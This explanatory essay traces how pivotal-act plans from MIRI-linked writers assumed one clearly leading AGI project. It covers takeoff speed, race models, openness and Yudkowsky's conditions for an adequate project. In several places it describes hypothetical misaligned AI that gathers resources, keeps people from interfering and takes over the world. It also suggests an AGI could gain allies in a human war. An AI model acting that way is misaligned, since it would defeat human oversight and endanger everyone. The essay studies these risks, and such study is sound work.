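# How pivotal-act plans presupposed one clearly leading AGI project

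## What a pivotal act is and why rivals set its deadline

In writing about AI risk, a pivotal act is an action, usually carried out with AI, that changes the situation so much that a good long-run outcome is settled or far more likely. The idea comes from writers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and chiefly from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Between about 2015 and 2022, they argued that a careful AI project should use its first sufficiently capable and trustworthy system for one limited job, stopping anyone else from building a system that kills everybody. Humanity could then work out the rest at its own pace. The plan's chances of working depended heavily on how many competitors the project had and how far behind they were.

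### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including science and engineering. Engineering matters most to the plan because the AI must produce some technology that people could not produce in time by themselves. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best human minds. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and is called fast if it takes days to months and gradual if it takes years or more.

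Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its builders intend, reliably enough that running it is safe. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first posted in 2022, Yudkowsky argues that this is very hard. A highly intelligent system can in principle have almost any goal, so intelligence does not ensure goodwill. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to gather resources, improve itself and keep people from interfering. An AGI indifferent to human welfare would therefore tend to get rid of humans even if it had no hostility toward them. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a failure with a system this strong would kill everyone who could learn from it. Yudkowsky therefore sets a low standard for success and would accept an AGI that did the necessary engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

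The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an AI that causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss) and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI (2017) arrived at the idea by reasoning backward from a good future, in the strategy section of a fundraising appeal. Nobody yet knows what the best long-run future looks like, and anyone who rushes to lock one in will probably get it badly wrong. People therefore need a stable period in which to improve their judgment and fully solve alignment. They can't have that stability while some developer might cause a catastrophe next year, so the acute risk has to end first. Ending it takes a powerful technology, and MIRI expected AGI to be the first means of developing one.

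The plan was to use AGI to protect the world from AGI. The first system would not have to govern the world or work out what humanity should want. MIRI hoped for a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.

### A deliberately narrow definition

Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 on Arbital, an online reference site that hosts many of his explanations of alignment. His entry, *Pivotal act*, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It also labels the term "guarded" to warn readers that they will want to stretch its meaning and should not.

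The worry behind the label is that when a debate shows a project matters less than its backers thought, they can nearly always find a chain of reasoning by which it is still relevant. Yudkowsky's example is an AI confined so tightly that it can only search for formal proofs of theorems its operators chose beforehand. The operators discard each proof after a machine has checked it, and learn only that the theorem is provable. Such a device might well be safe. Its defenders could add that it would advance mathematics, which alignment research uses. But mathematical progress has many other inputs, and the day after the device starts running, the world is in the same danger as before.

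Yudkowsky treats a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment the same way. Unemployment might slow growth, which might make countries more hostile, which might make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link could hold and the paper would still make only a tiny difference. He feared that funders who accepted such arguments would pay for ordinary academic work that somebody already knew how to finish.

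An AI might be able to scan human brains and run them as software. Its operators could use it to copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each copy about 27 years of thinking time per calendar day. The copies might still fail to solve alignment. Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal anyway, because the copies would not exist without the AI and because the best strategy afterward is drastically different from the best strategy before.

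He also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. A few aces stand for superintelligences, and many other cards stand for lesser AI systems such as chess programs. The dealing goes on until someone draws a red ace (a good outcome), a black ace (a fatal one) or some card that stops the game. Someone who says companies will build voice assistants instead of general AI, because that is what consumers want, has only named a card that comes up earlier, and the dealing continues after it.

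- A joker that permanently kept every ace in the deck would be hugely significant, though not necessarily good.
- A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game goes on. The fast-running researchers are supposed to be a card like this.
- A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable and would still not qualify. Neither would one that slowed the dealing by 1%.

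Arbital also lists real-world candidates, including uploading researchers, making some humans qualitatively smarter than anyone now alive, and preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, even if only for a time. A world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is a borderline case. Curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, do not count.

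The last of these has now happened. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, which he found with the AI model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear about it. By his own test, Yudkowsky was right not to count the theorem as pivotal, because knowing that it is true stops nobody from building a dangerous AI. But rival projects may learn something from the proof about which AI capabilities are still to come.

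### How the meaning shifted

Until late 2021, the Arbital entry used "pivotal" for any event that would decide the far future, for good or bad, so a hostile AI taking over the universe was also a pivotal event. This caused confusion because wrecking the world is probably much easier than saving it, so the answer to "how hard is a pivotal act?" depends on whether wrecking counts. Researchers also lacked a precise term for the good events alone. The revised entry uses "pivotal act" for those, "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" for both. Texts from before the change may use the wider sense.

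The term took some years to catch on. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a 2022 forum post, describes hearing it in discussion only from 2020, and seeing it spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations about AI in 2021. The post complains that most people picked up the term from context and never read the entry, and that some had begun to use it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades.

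Whether delay counts as pivotal is less clear than the complaint suggests. One reply under the post points out that buying time can be pivotal if somebody has a second plan that needs that much time. For example, if a project knows how to reach a good outcome provided humanity survives six years past the arrival of AGI, then six years of safety is enough. Without a second plan, six years of safety would only postpone the danger.

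Another commenter wanted to drop the term, arguing that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and pushes people toward heroics. The commenter compared the problem to making a nuclear power plant safe, where most of the safety comes from many layers of defense rather than one dramatic intervention. A defender of the concept replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future unless somebody deliberately does something large. A better definition would not settle this disagreement, which is about how the world works, but the two sides could still agree on what the term meant. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay that favors many acts by many institutions, describes a pivotal act much as proponents of such acts do, as one large act sufficient to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer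 one.

### Why somebody has to act, and by when

The case for a pivotal act has four steps. Yudkowsky gives most of it in the opening points of *AGI Ruin*.

1. **Dangerous AI becomes buildable.** The world cannot simply decide against it, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them.
2. **More and more actors become able to build it.** As hardware and methods improve, the job takes a smaller share of the world's computing power, and weaker organizations come within reach of it. If all the strongest actors held back together, they would postpone this without preventing it, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.
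3. **One careless builder is enough for disaster.** Malice is not necessary. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, an entry that places alignment among humanity's other long-run problems, rates malicious builders as much less likely than careless ones. Other people's caution does not cancel out the one exception. If seven projects each ran an independent one-in-ten risk of catastrophe, the chance that all seven would avoid it is slightly under half.
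4. **Whoever gets there first must therefore change the situation before the others arrive.** Building a safe system and then stopping does not help, since the next project will build its own.

The fourth step rules out many otherwise attractive proposals. An AI that doesn't have to accomplish anything is easy to make safe. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is also very safe, but owning one does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world when it catches up. He concludes that no weak pivotal act exists, because reliably preventing every other group from building AGI takes a great deal of power, and a system that powerful is safe only if its builders have aligned it. (His usual example of the power required was an AI able to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI models, though he said he was not advocating this.) So in his view the leading project cannot use a harmless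 system to act early and at little risk. It has to do the hard alignment work first, while its rivals are catching up.

This is why rivals set the deadline. The leader's own progress determines when it could start on a pivotal act. Its competitors' progress determines when it must have finished. One can write the requirement as an inequality. Let *L* be the lead, the time between the leading project reaching a dangerous level of capability and its nearest rival reaching the same level. Let *A* be the time the leader then spends making its system safe, and *P* the time the act itself takes. The plan needs

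*A* + *P* < *L*.

The leader's speed matters only through its effect on *L*. If a project reaches AGI a year sooner but its rivals copy its methods and also get there a year sooner, *L* has not changed and the project has gained nothing. Exceptional care does not help either if it takes longer than *L*.

The extra time in *A* puts a careful project at a disadvantage. In the Arbital page *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one careful and the other cutting every corner, and argues that the careful one will normally finish well behind. Some of his reasons also apply to other kinds of engineering. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs far more testing than a machine in a workshop, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. Other reasons are specific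 to AI. The careful project has to build extra components to monitor its system, and it cannot use a huge opaque neural network where it needs to understand what is going on. People have to approve the system's major actions, which limits how fast it can work. When something inexplicable happens, the team has to stop and find out why, while a reckless team would patch the fault and carry on. The careful team also cannot save time by guarding only the weak points, because it does not know in advance which part will nearly fail.

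So if a careful project and a careless one have equal means, the careless one wins. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a forum post on how a leading team might lose its advantage, includes the same conclusion, that by default safety-conscious groups will not be able to stabilize the situation before less careful ones race past them. The plan can work only if circumstances favor the careful project in three ways.

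A group that will move more slowly than its rivals once AGI is within reach has to get to that point before they do, which in practice means having much greater resources.

A pivotal act needs few competitors because it has to stop every one of them, and each additional rival might be closer behind than anyone thought, or more reckless. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that the act must come while the number of actors with AGI is "few or one".

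The project also needs closure, these writers' usual term for the ability to keep code, designs and insights within a trusted group. Much of a technical lead is knowledge that rivals lack. Computing power is hard to steal, but a rival who steals the code or reads a published insight can gain in an afternoon what took the leader months to work out. A project without closure could gain a lead and, as the *Brainstorm* post warns, immediately lose it.

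## Before 2017: theories of how the first project could win

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the declared mission of creating a friendly AI that would improve itself. The founders were in a hurry at first, because they assumed that anything smarter than people would also be more moral. Around 2003 the institute dropped that assumption and began to treat friendliness as a hard problem, but it still expected to build the AI itself, or to see some very similar group do so. It intended the finished system to be what these writers call a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own judgment and looks after humanity's future indefinitely. In 2013 MIRI amended its bylaws so that it would build such an AI only if necessary, and over the next few years it moved to the smaller goal of an AI for one limited task.

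Both plans require one project to finish first by a clear margin. If a friendly sovereign is built second, another AI may already control the world. Yudkowsky had argued at length with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute, brought a version of the argument to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

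### How long a takeoff lasts, and how far behind the next project is

Bostrom discusses this in chapter 5, which Katja Grace (2014) summarized for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. His central term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough to dominate the world. A project with this advantage might choose not to use it, or it may use it to form a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. A pivotal act requires a somewhat smaller advantage, since the project only has to stop other people's AIs. But the advantage must still be enormous, because some of those people will be governments or have government backing.

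Whether a project can get far enough ahead to win depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the next one. In Bostrom's scheme, which Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Other writers use "fast" for anything up to several months. To estimate the gap, Bostrom looked at past technology races, including those for bombs and for space, where leaders were typically a few months to a few years ahead. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, just over four years later. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite less than four months before the United States did.

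If AI projects are spaced like that, the leader finishes a fast takeoff before the second project starts its own. To see how much the takeoff's length matters, suppose the leader is nine months ahead and each project's capability doubles twelve times at a steady rate during takeoff, ending about 4,000 times as high as it began.

| Length of takeoff | Second project's position when the leader finishes | Leader's capability relative to the second project's |
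|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Not yet started | 4,096 times |
| 12 months | 3 months in | 512 times |
| 30 years | 29 years and 3 months in | 1.2 times |

In the twelve-month case, the second project is only a quarter of the way through its takeoff when the first finishes, and it is still far behind because most of the growth comes at the end. Bostrom also argues that the first project might win even if the second starts its takeoff before the first has finished. In the thirty-year case, the same nine-month lead gives the first project about as much advantage as having a slightly better product.

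*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses weapons to contrast two kinds of technological lead. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes. When it invented the atomic bomb, they had nothing comparable, because a slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys half a city doesn't exist. The essay likens AI to the stealth bomber in all but the most extreme scenarios. In a fast takeoff, however, it says Americans could go to sleep six months behind China and wake up to find that China has nanotechnology and starships.

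Even a long lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but did not come to rule the world. Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One thought it might have succeeded by attacking Soviet cities early and quickly following with more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would not have collapsed after losing a few cities. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have found it hard to do so.

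The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are a closer match for a small group, since Cortés and Pizarro each set out with a few hundred men. But disease and many local allies also helped them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written about AI takeovers, answered that an AGI could have allies too. It might advise one side in a war between humans and be in charge when the war ended.

### Why a takeoff might be fast

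Bostrom's argument for speed starts from a definition:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Effort should rise when AI reaches human level, at first because success attracts money and researchers, and later because the AI does more of the work itself. Bostrom calls the point where the AI contributes most of its own improvement the crossover, and beyond it each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. Recalcitrance might meanwhile fall if researchers find one last insight that makes everything else work, the AI reads the whole internet, or the project buys more hardware. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but he did not rule out a slow one.

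Grace thought the case was weak. An AI that gains a lot from reading the internet or from extra hardware would probably have used both before reaching human level. More effort also doesn't mean that the project will end up doing more useful work than the rest of the world, and Bostrom gave no figures to show that it would. Grace used Google to illustrate how distant that crossover might be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, it would save 0.05% of its labor, and its next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. She also looked for evidence that a surge in funding speeds up a technology's progress. Public spending on renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but she found surprisingly little relation between spending and the measures of progress.

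She also commented that before the crossover, by definition, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world. That suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, also reported doubts from other researchers. Hanson regarded "intelligence" as a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules. He thought there was no one place to improve it, so he could not see how a single project would do so vastly faster than everybody else. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, suspected that AI research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. Brundage did not think anyone could resolve this without a much better account of what intelligence is and how far people can improve it, but he still thought Bostrom had shown that the possibility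 deserved serious research.

### Christiano's reply: one project against the world

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contributed a dissenting passage to Grace's summary of chapter 5. He pointed out that new technologies do not usually let a small group dominate. A small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to offset the group's smaller size. The group also has a strong reason to sell or lease the technology, because most technologies are more useful on a larger scale. Even in wartime, when sharing helps the enemy, coalitions form and share among themselves until only a few factions are left. Anyone who expects AI to produce a single winner therefore has to explain why AI is unusual.

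Bostrom argued that the first project could win through an abrupt jump in productivity, and Christiano estimated how large that jump would have to be. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase to outcompete the rest of the world. Ten thousand times a billion dollars is $10 trillion, and the world economy produced roughly $80 trillion in 2014. Christiano noted that even that jump would leave the team with a modest share of total output, and that a 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He found a jump of this kind conceivable but unlikely.

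One reader objected that a project could control the world without having half its output. Enough power over a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and an AI could steal what it did not produce. Christiano answered that theft only helps a project that is better at stealing than everyone else. He thought it much more likely that other people would take a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with taking theirs. The one exception he considered realistic was that AI research capacity might suddenly turn out to be worth far more than anyone had thought, in which case a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them.

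The objection about output has some merit, and it applies with more force to a pivotal act, which doesn't require anyone to run the world economy. But the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Whether the first project could win therefore depended almost entirely on the speed of takeoff, which other writers took up again from 2018.

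### A race in which caution can cost the win

A leading project can give up some of its lead to work on safety, and its rivals can gain ground by doing less safety work. Comparing the takeoff with the gap leaves out these choices because it treats the gap as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of them. MIRI's announcement of the paper mentioned that Carl Shulman worked on it while he was a research fellow there.

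The model has these ingredients:

- There are *n* teams trying to build the first AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill decides the race, and a low *µ* means that a team gains a lot by cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. If it wins, *s* is the probability that its AI works as intended, and 1 − *s* is the probability of a disaster.
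- All teams share a level of enmity *e* between 0 and 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so any caution puts a team at a disadvantage. Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

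When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1 and an enmity of 1, the lead is 0.4, so the winner's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader were any more careful, its rival could win by abandoning all precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.8, because the second team has less to gain from a reckless attempt to win. This closely resembles the requirement that *A* + *P* be smaller than *L*, since in both cases the lead limits how careful a team can be.

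If capabilities are drawn as in the model, the average gap between the best and second-best of *n* teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so the lead shrinks as more teams join. For *µ* = 2, it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

The calculation changes when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than seeing another team win. But it also runs an extra risk of *ε* in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win, so its own recklessness is unlikely to cause harm.

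In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the most risk. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The danger is greater with five teams than with two in every row of the table. With two teams, it is also greater when they have any knowledge of how the race stands, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They thought the real situation when they wrote was close to ignorance, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. If so, the danger should rise as AGI gets closer and the teams learn where they stand.

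More teams can reduce risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. At *e* = 1 and *µ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. In most other circumstances, risk is lower in the model with fewer and friendlier teams, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest persuading groups to merge. They also note that restricting knowledge can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot or the teams are hostile, but that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust teams need to reach agreements.

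The model leaves out several things, some of which the paper lists. Every team has the same enmity toward every other, information is either perfect or absent, and the teams go straight to equilibrium instead of reacting to one another over time. Teams also can't steal or copy a rival's work, or be wrong about each other, though such mistakes have mattered in real races. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Manhattan Project and the supposed "missile gap" of the 1950s, describes two occasions when able and well-meaning Americans raced against a rival that was not really racing.

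The model's most important omission for pivotal acts is what happens after the first AI is built. The game ends there, and if that AI is safe, everyone is safe. No second, careless team finishes a year later. The model therefore assumes the outcome that a pivotal act is supposed to bring about.

### Dewey's four ways to end the danger

Dewey (2015) considers those later projects in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*. If each one carries some risk of existential catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival shrinks exponentially until something ends the period of risk. Dewey identifies four classes of strategy that could plausibly end that period.

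International coordination is the only theory that doesn't require a leading project. Governments could agree to restrict dangerous projects, or to run a joint one, even if their own developers were exactly level. Such an agreement would be hard to reach and to keep. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which Bostrom also discusses, would have put nuclear technology under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it because the communist countries would have been outvoted. An AI agreement might be easier to cheat on than a nuclear one. A country that breaks a nuclear agreement has to build reactors and obtain fissile material, but one of Grace's readers remarked that a country leaving a joint AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives.

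The second class is a sovereign AI, much like the one MIRI first hoped to build. It requires a leading project, because the sovereign has to be in place before anyone finishes a dangerous rival AI. The third class, an AI-empowered project, also requires a leading project. Here people use AI to gain the means to end the risk. This is the closest of the four classes to a pivotal act with a minimal aligned AGI. It may need a longer lead than a sovereign would, since human operators have to direct and check the work.

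Dewey's last class is some other decisive technological advantage. Whoever used it would need to lead in that technology and have it working before AGI arrived. The leading AI developer would have no particular advantage in getting it.

Dewey also held that a strategy must still work if governments nationalize, regulate or restrict AI projects. Bostrom expected major powers to monitor AI projects or take them over if they saw an intelligence explosion coming, and large projects are the easiest to monitor. A private project counting on its lead could therefore be years ahead of its competitors and still lose control of its AI to its own government before using it. Dewey's other two requirements fit the pivotal-act argument well: controlling an AI takes work beyond building one, and many projects will be unable or unwilling to do that work.

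### What openness does to a lead

A project may also lose its lead by sharing its work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) examined what happens when developers promptly release their source code and publish their algorithms and ideas. He expected open development to make the last stages of the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can run AI that is nearly the best in the world.

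A leader with rivals close behind can't pause to work on safety without risking its lead. Bostrom's example is a method of control that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the AI is working. A project that is a year ahead can do this and still have six months for a pivotal act. If its rivals have been using its published code and are only three months behind, they pass it halfway through the safety work. A leader with a small lead also can't accept a safety measure that makes its AI much less effective, such as one that makes it run a hundred times slower. In a large enough pool of competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

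A project would keep some of its lead after publishing its ideas, because copying them takes time and effort. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom had argued that even a project that closely watched the leader might need months to change its approach. One of Grace's readers asked why a rival with access to the leader's code would not just run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might be written for different hardware. These delays could decide the outcome of a takeoff that lasted days, but they would not be long enough for six months of safety work.

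One argument for openness was that it would prevent a single winner. Elon Musk, one of the founders of OpenAI, argued in 2015 that the best defense against misuse of AI was for as many people as possible to have it. On this view, many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check. Bostrom was doubtful, because competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once shared the planet with them, and because AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw. He favored openness about safety methods and a project's goals, but was concerned about openness mainly in source code and scientific results, and possibly in what a project's AI can do.

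A project that took this advice would have departed from the field's usual practice. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest work, and staff and interns who changed employers took ideas with them. *Superintelligence 28*, a later post in the reading group, includes a comment by Brundage that strict secrecy makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental slog. Bostrom observed that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations, and that this is probably most true of the most capable young researchers. A project that kept its work secret to protect its lead would therefore have had more trouble hiring the people it needed to stay ahead.

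## 2017: the conditions a leading project had to meet

By the end of 2017, writers around MIRI had set out in some detail, mostly in two documents, how a single project might use AGI to end the danger. The strategy section of MIRI's December fundraising appeal lists the events that would have to happen. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* describes the kind of project that could bring them about. He wrote it in November 2017, but MIRI did not publish it until May 2022.

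### Working backward to a project with a lead

The appeal works back from a good future to 2017 in eight numbered steps. At each point MIRI asked what would most likely have led to the step it had just written down. The first three steps are the good long-run future, the stable period and the end of the acute risk period.

Under step 3, the leading project should use its power only to remove the time pressure, and should leave the larger decisions for later.

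Step 4 is a technology that can end the risk. MIRI thought several future technologies might do so, though the appeal doesn't name them. Step 5 is to get such a technology soon enough by using AGI for a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. The AI would be task-directed, meaning it does particular jobs its operators give it. MIRI did not know who would develop AGI. It might be a small Silicon Valley startup or a large multinational collaboration, depending partly on how much capital early AGI needed. This uncertainty matters for the plan because if a startup can afford to build AGI, many rivals can too.

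Step 6 is the minimal aligned AGI. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI reports that at least two people misread the phrase as "minimally aligned", or thought MIRI was offering weak systems as a substitute for hard work on safety. MIRI wanted both minimal capabilities and hard work on safety. Every extra capability has to be aligned and adds ways to fail, so even a team with excellent safety work should build the least capable system that can do the job. *Minimality principle*, a short reference entry Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017, adds that designers should minimize the danger in the AI's thinking, because a plan with few alarming physical actions may still require very dangerous thought. For instance, an AI that searches for strategies across every field of knowledge at once is riskier than one that searches within a single field. The designers should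 make these broad searches rare, and have operators approve each one and check the result.

A commenter asked Bensinger whether a team with one unsolved safety problem could run its system anyway, at a scale too small for the problem to appear. Bensinger thought a team that had to rely on this would be in a very bad position. It is better to have a system that never searches for harmful solutions than one that searches for them but lacks the hardware to find them. The difference would matter if someone stole the system, because a thief can add hardware.

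Another commenter doubted that anyone could build a minimal AGI. A machine that does arithmetic correctly does all of it, so nobody can build a minimal arithmetician, and intelligence might turn out to rest on some equally simple method. If so, the first AGI would start out near the top of the range of ability, and its builders could not choose a modest level. The plan depends on this being false. AI research up to 2017 gave the plan some support, since researchers had built many systems of intermediate ability, but none of them was general.

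Step 7a is a technological edge held by an "operationally adequate" project, one with a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. Step 7b is a thorough understanding of the system. Its developers should be able to account for all the serious computation inside it, and should make only changes that preserve this understanding. Developers who follow this rule give up many quick improvements, so 7b increases the need for the lead in 7a.

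Step 8 is for leading researchers to steer early toward kinds of AI that people can understand and align. MIRI thought that most approaches to AGI would need several more years of work if developers tried to align them afterward.

Bensinger had also met people who mistook the list for MIRI's organizational plan. MIRI was not trying to build AGI. It spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and hoped to hire around ten research staff over the next two years. It worked only on step 8, mainly by studying gaps in the theory of how an agent reasons about a world that contains it. MIRI (2017) described the outline in its December newsletter as the most likely sequence of events that could lead to good outcomes. Because MIRI started by assuming a good outcome and then asked how it had come about, even the most likely sequence could be improbable. The appeal also mentions less likely paths that deserved some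 of the world's resources.

### Six conditions

The appeal promised more detail about what made a project adequate. Bensinger later explained that MIRI had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing. Yudkowsky's document already contained that detail. He had written it for an AI researcher who wanted to know what a good project would look like. Under each of its six headings, he described several levels of performance, usually "token", "improving", "adequate" and "excellent".

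Three of the conditions concern the people in charge.

- *Trustworthy command* means that everyone with legal or practical control of the AI understands that alignment is difficult and dangerous. An adequate board would not object if the technical leaders had a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI. Yudkowsky's example of the wrong person was Larry Page, a founder of Google, who in his account expected AGI to be friendly automatically and might object to alignment as keeping it "chained up".
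- *Common good commitment* covers both the welfare of people now alive and the very long-run future. The project must also be humble enough to hold back from many things that seem like good ideas to it, and put first not destroying humanity.
- *Alignment mindset* requires a technical leader who can invent new and deep safety measures, and who has enough authority to get them carried out. Everyone else has to expect the work to be terribly hard.

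Yudkowsky thought the last of these was the hardest to meet, because people who lack the skill can't recognize it in others. The programmer and investor Paul Graham had noticed the same difficulty in design, where an executive without taste can't tell which designers have it and so hires someone who only seems to. Yudkowsky thought that only he, Paul Christiano and possibly MIRI's director Nate Soares could fill the role or vouch for someone who could. He suggested looking for more candidates among computer security researchers. Outsiders could not easily check this judgment, and it made the number of adequate projects depend on a few people who mostly knew one another.

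The other three conditions are resources, closure and operational security ("opsec", protecting secrets from thieves and spies). They determine how long a project stays ahead.

| Condition | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | Can reach a chosen goal at least a year ahead of the general field | Two years ahead of anyone else |
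| Closure | Staff can leave a discovery unpublished, at some cost to themselves | A closed group works inside a more open organization | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Encryption and nondisclosure agreements | A major government can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |

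A project had to meet all six conditions, and Yudkowsky did not expect doing well on five to make up for failing the sixth. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about an invented company that builds trading drones, gives the reasoning. When a project's prospects are very poor, improvements multiply its odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds are a million to one against it and good advice makes success five times as likely, the odds are still 200,000 to one against. If meeting each of the six conditions instead improved those million-to-one odds tenfold, a project that met five would have about a 9% chance of success, and meeting the sixth would raise it to 50%. The tenfold figure is only an illustration of why a project with excellent researchers and poor security might have almost no hope.

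### How much of an advantage a careful project needs

In Yudkowsky's summary of the resource condition, the project needs a lead of at least one year over less cautious projects, from any mix of computing power, skilled labor and insights it has kept to itself. His standard for "adequate" is a two-year lead, with no obvious way for competitors to catch up even if they tried. The one-year standard is also lower because it measures the project's lead over the general field. He added that it held only as long as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, didn't decide to do the same thing first. A lead over the general field is not enough, because a pivotal act has to stop the closest rival.

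A project needs a larger advantage if it works carefully, because careful work takes longer. The security expert in MIRI's dialogue estimates that, with the same people and tools, building a novel system carefully takes 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. She calls this a very optimistic lower bound, and Yudkowsky had used the same figures for AGI earlier in 2017. If a careless project needs four years, an equally equipped careful one needs six. To finish a year before the careless project, the careful one has to do six years' work in three, twice as fast as it would with equal means. To finish two years before, it has to work three times as fast.

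The drone company's investor hopes that good practices might make the careful team faster. The expert answers that anyone with the same tools can use a fast, careful method without the care and go faster still. A careful project can therefore gain on its rivals only if it has something they don't.

Closure is meant to keep rivals from learning some of what the leading project knows. Yudkowsky wrote that when a project considers withholding a particular idea, someone always objects that another group will publish a similar one six months later anyway. That may often be correct, but six months can be a large part of the lead this kind of plan needs. A project that holds back many ideas may also gain more than six months if its rivals need several of them together.

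Adding staff gives a project more resources but makes closure harder to maintain, because more people can leak its secrets. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking something important during the critical period, the chance of at least one leak is 18% for a group of 20 and 99% for a group of 500. An adequate project reduces this risk by dividing its knowledge into compartments, so that few people know enough to do much harm.

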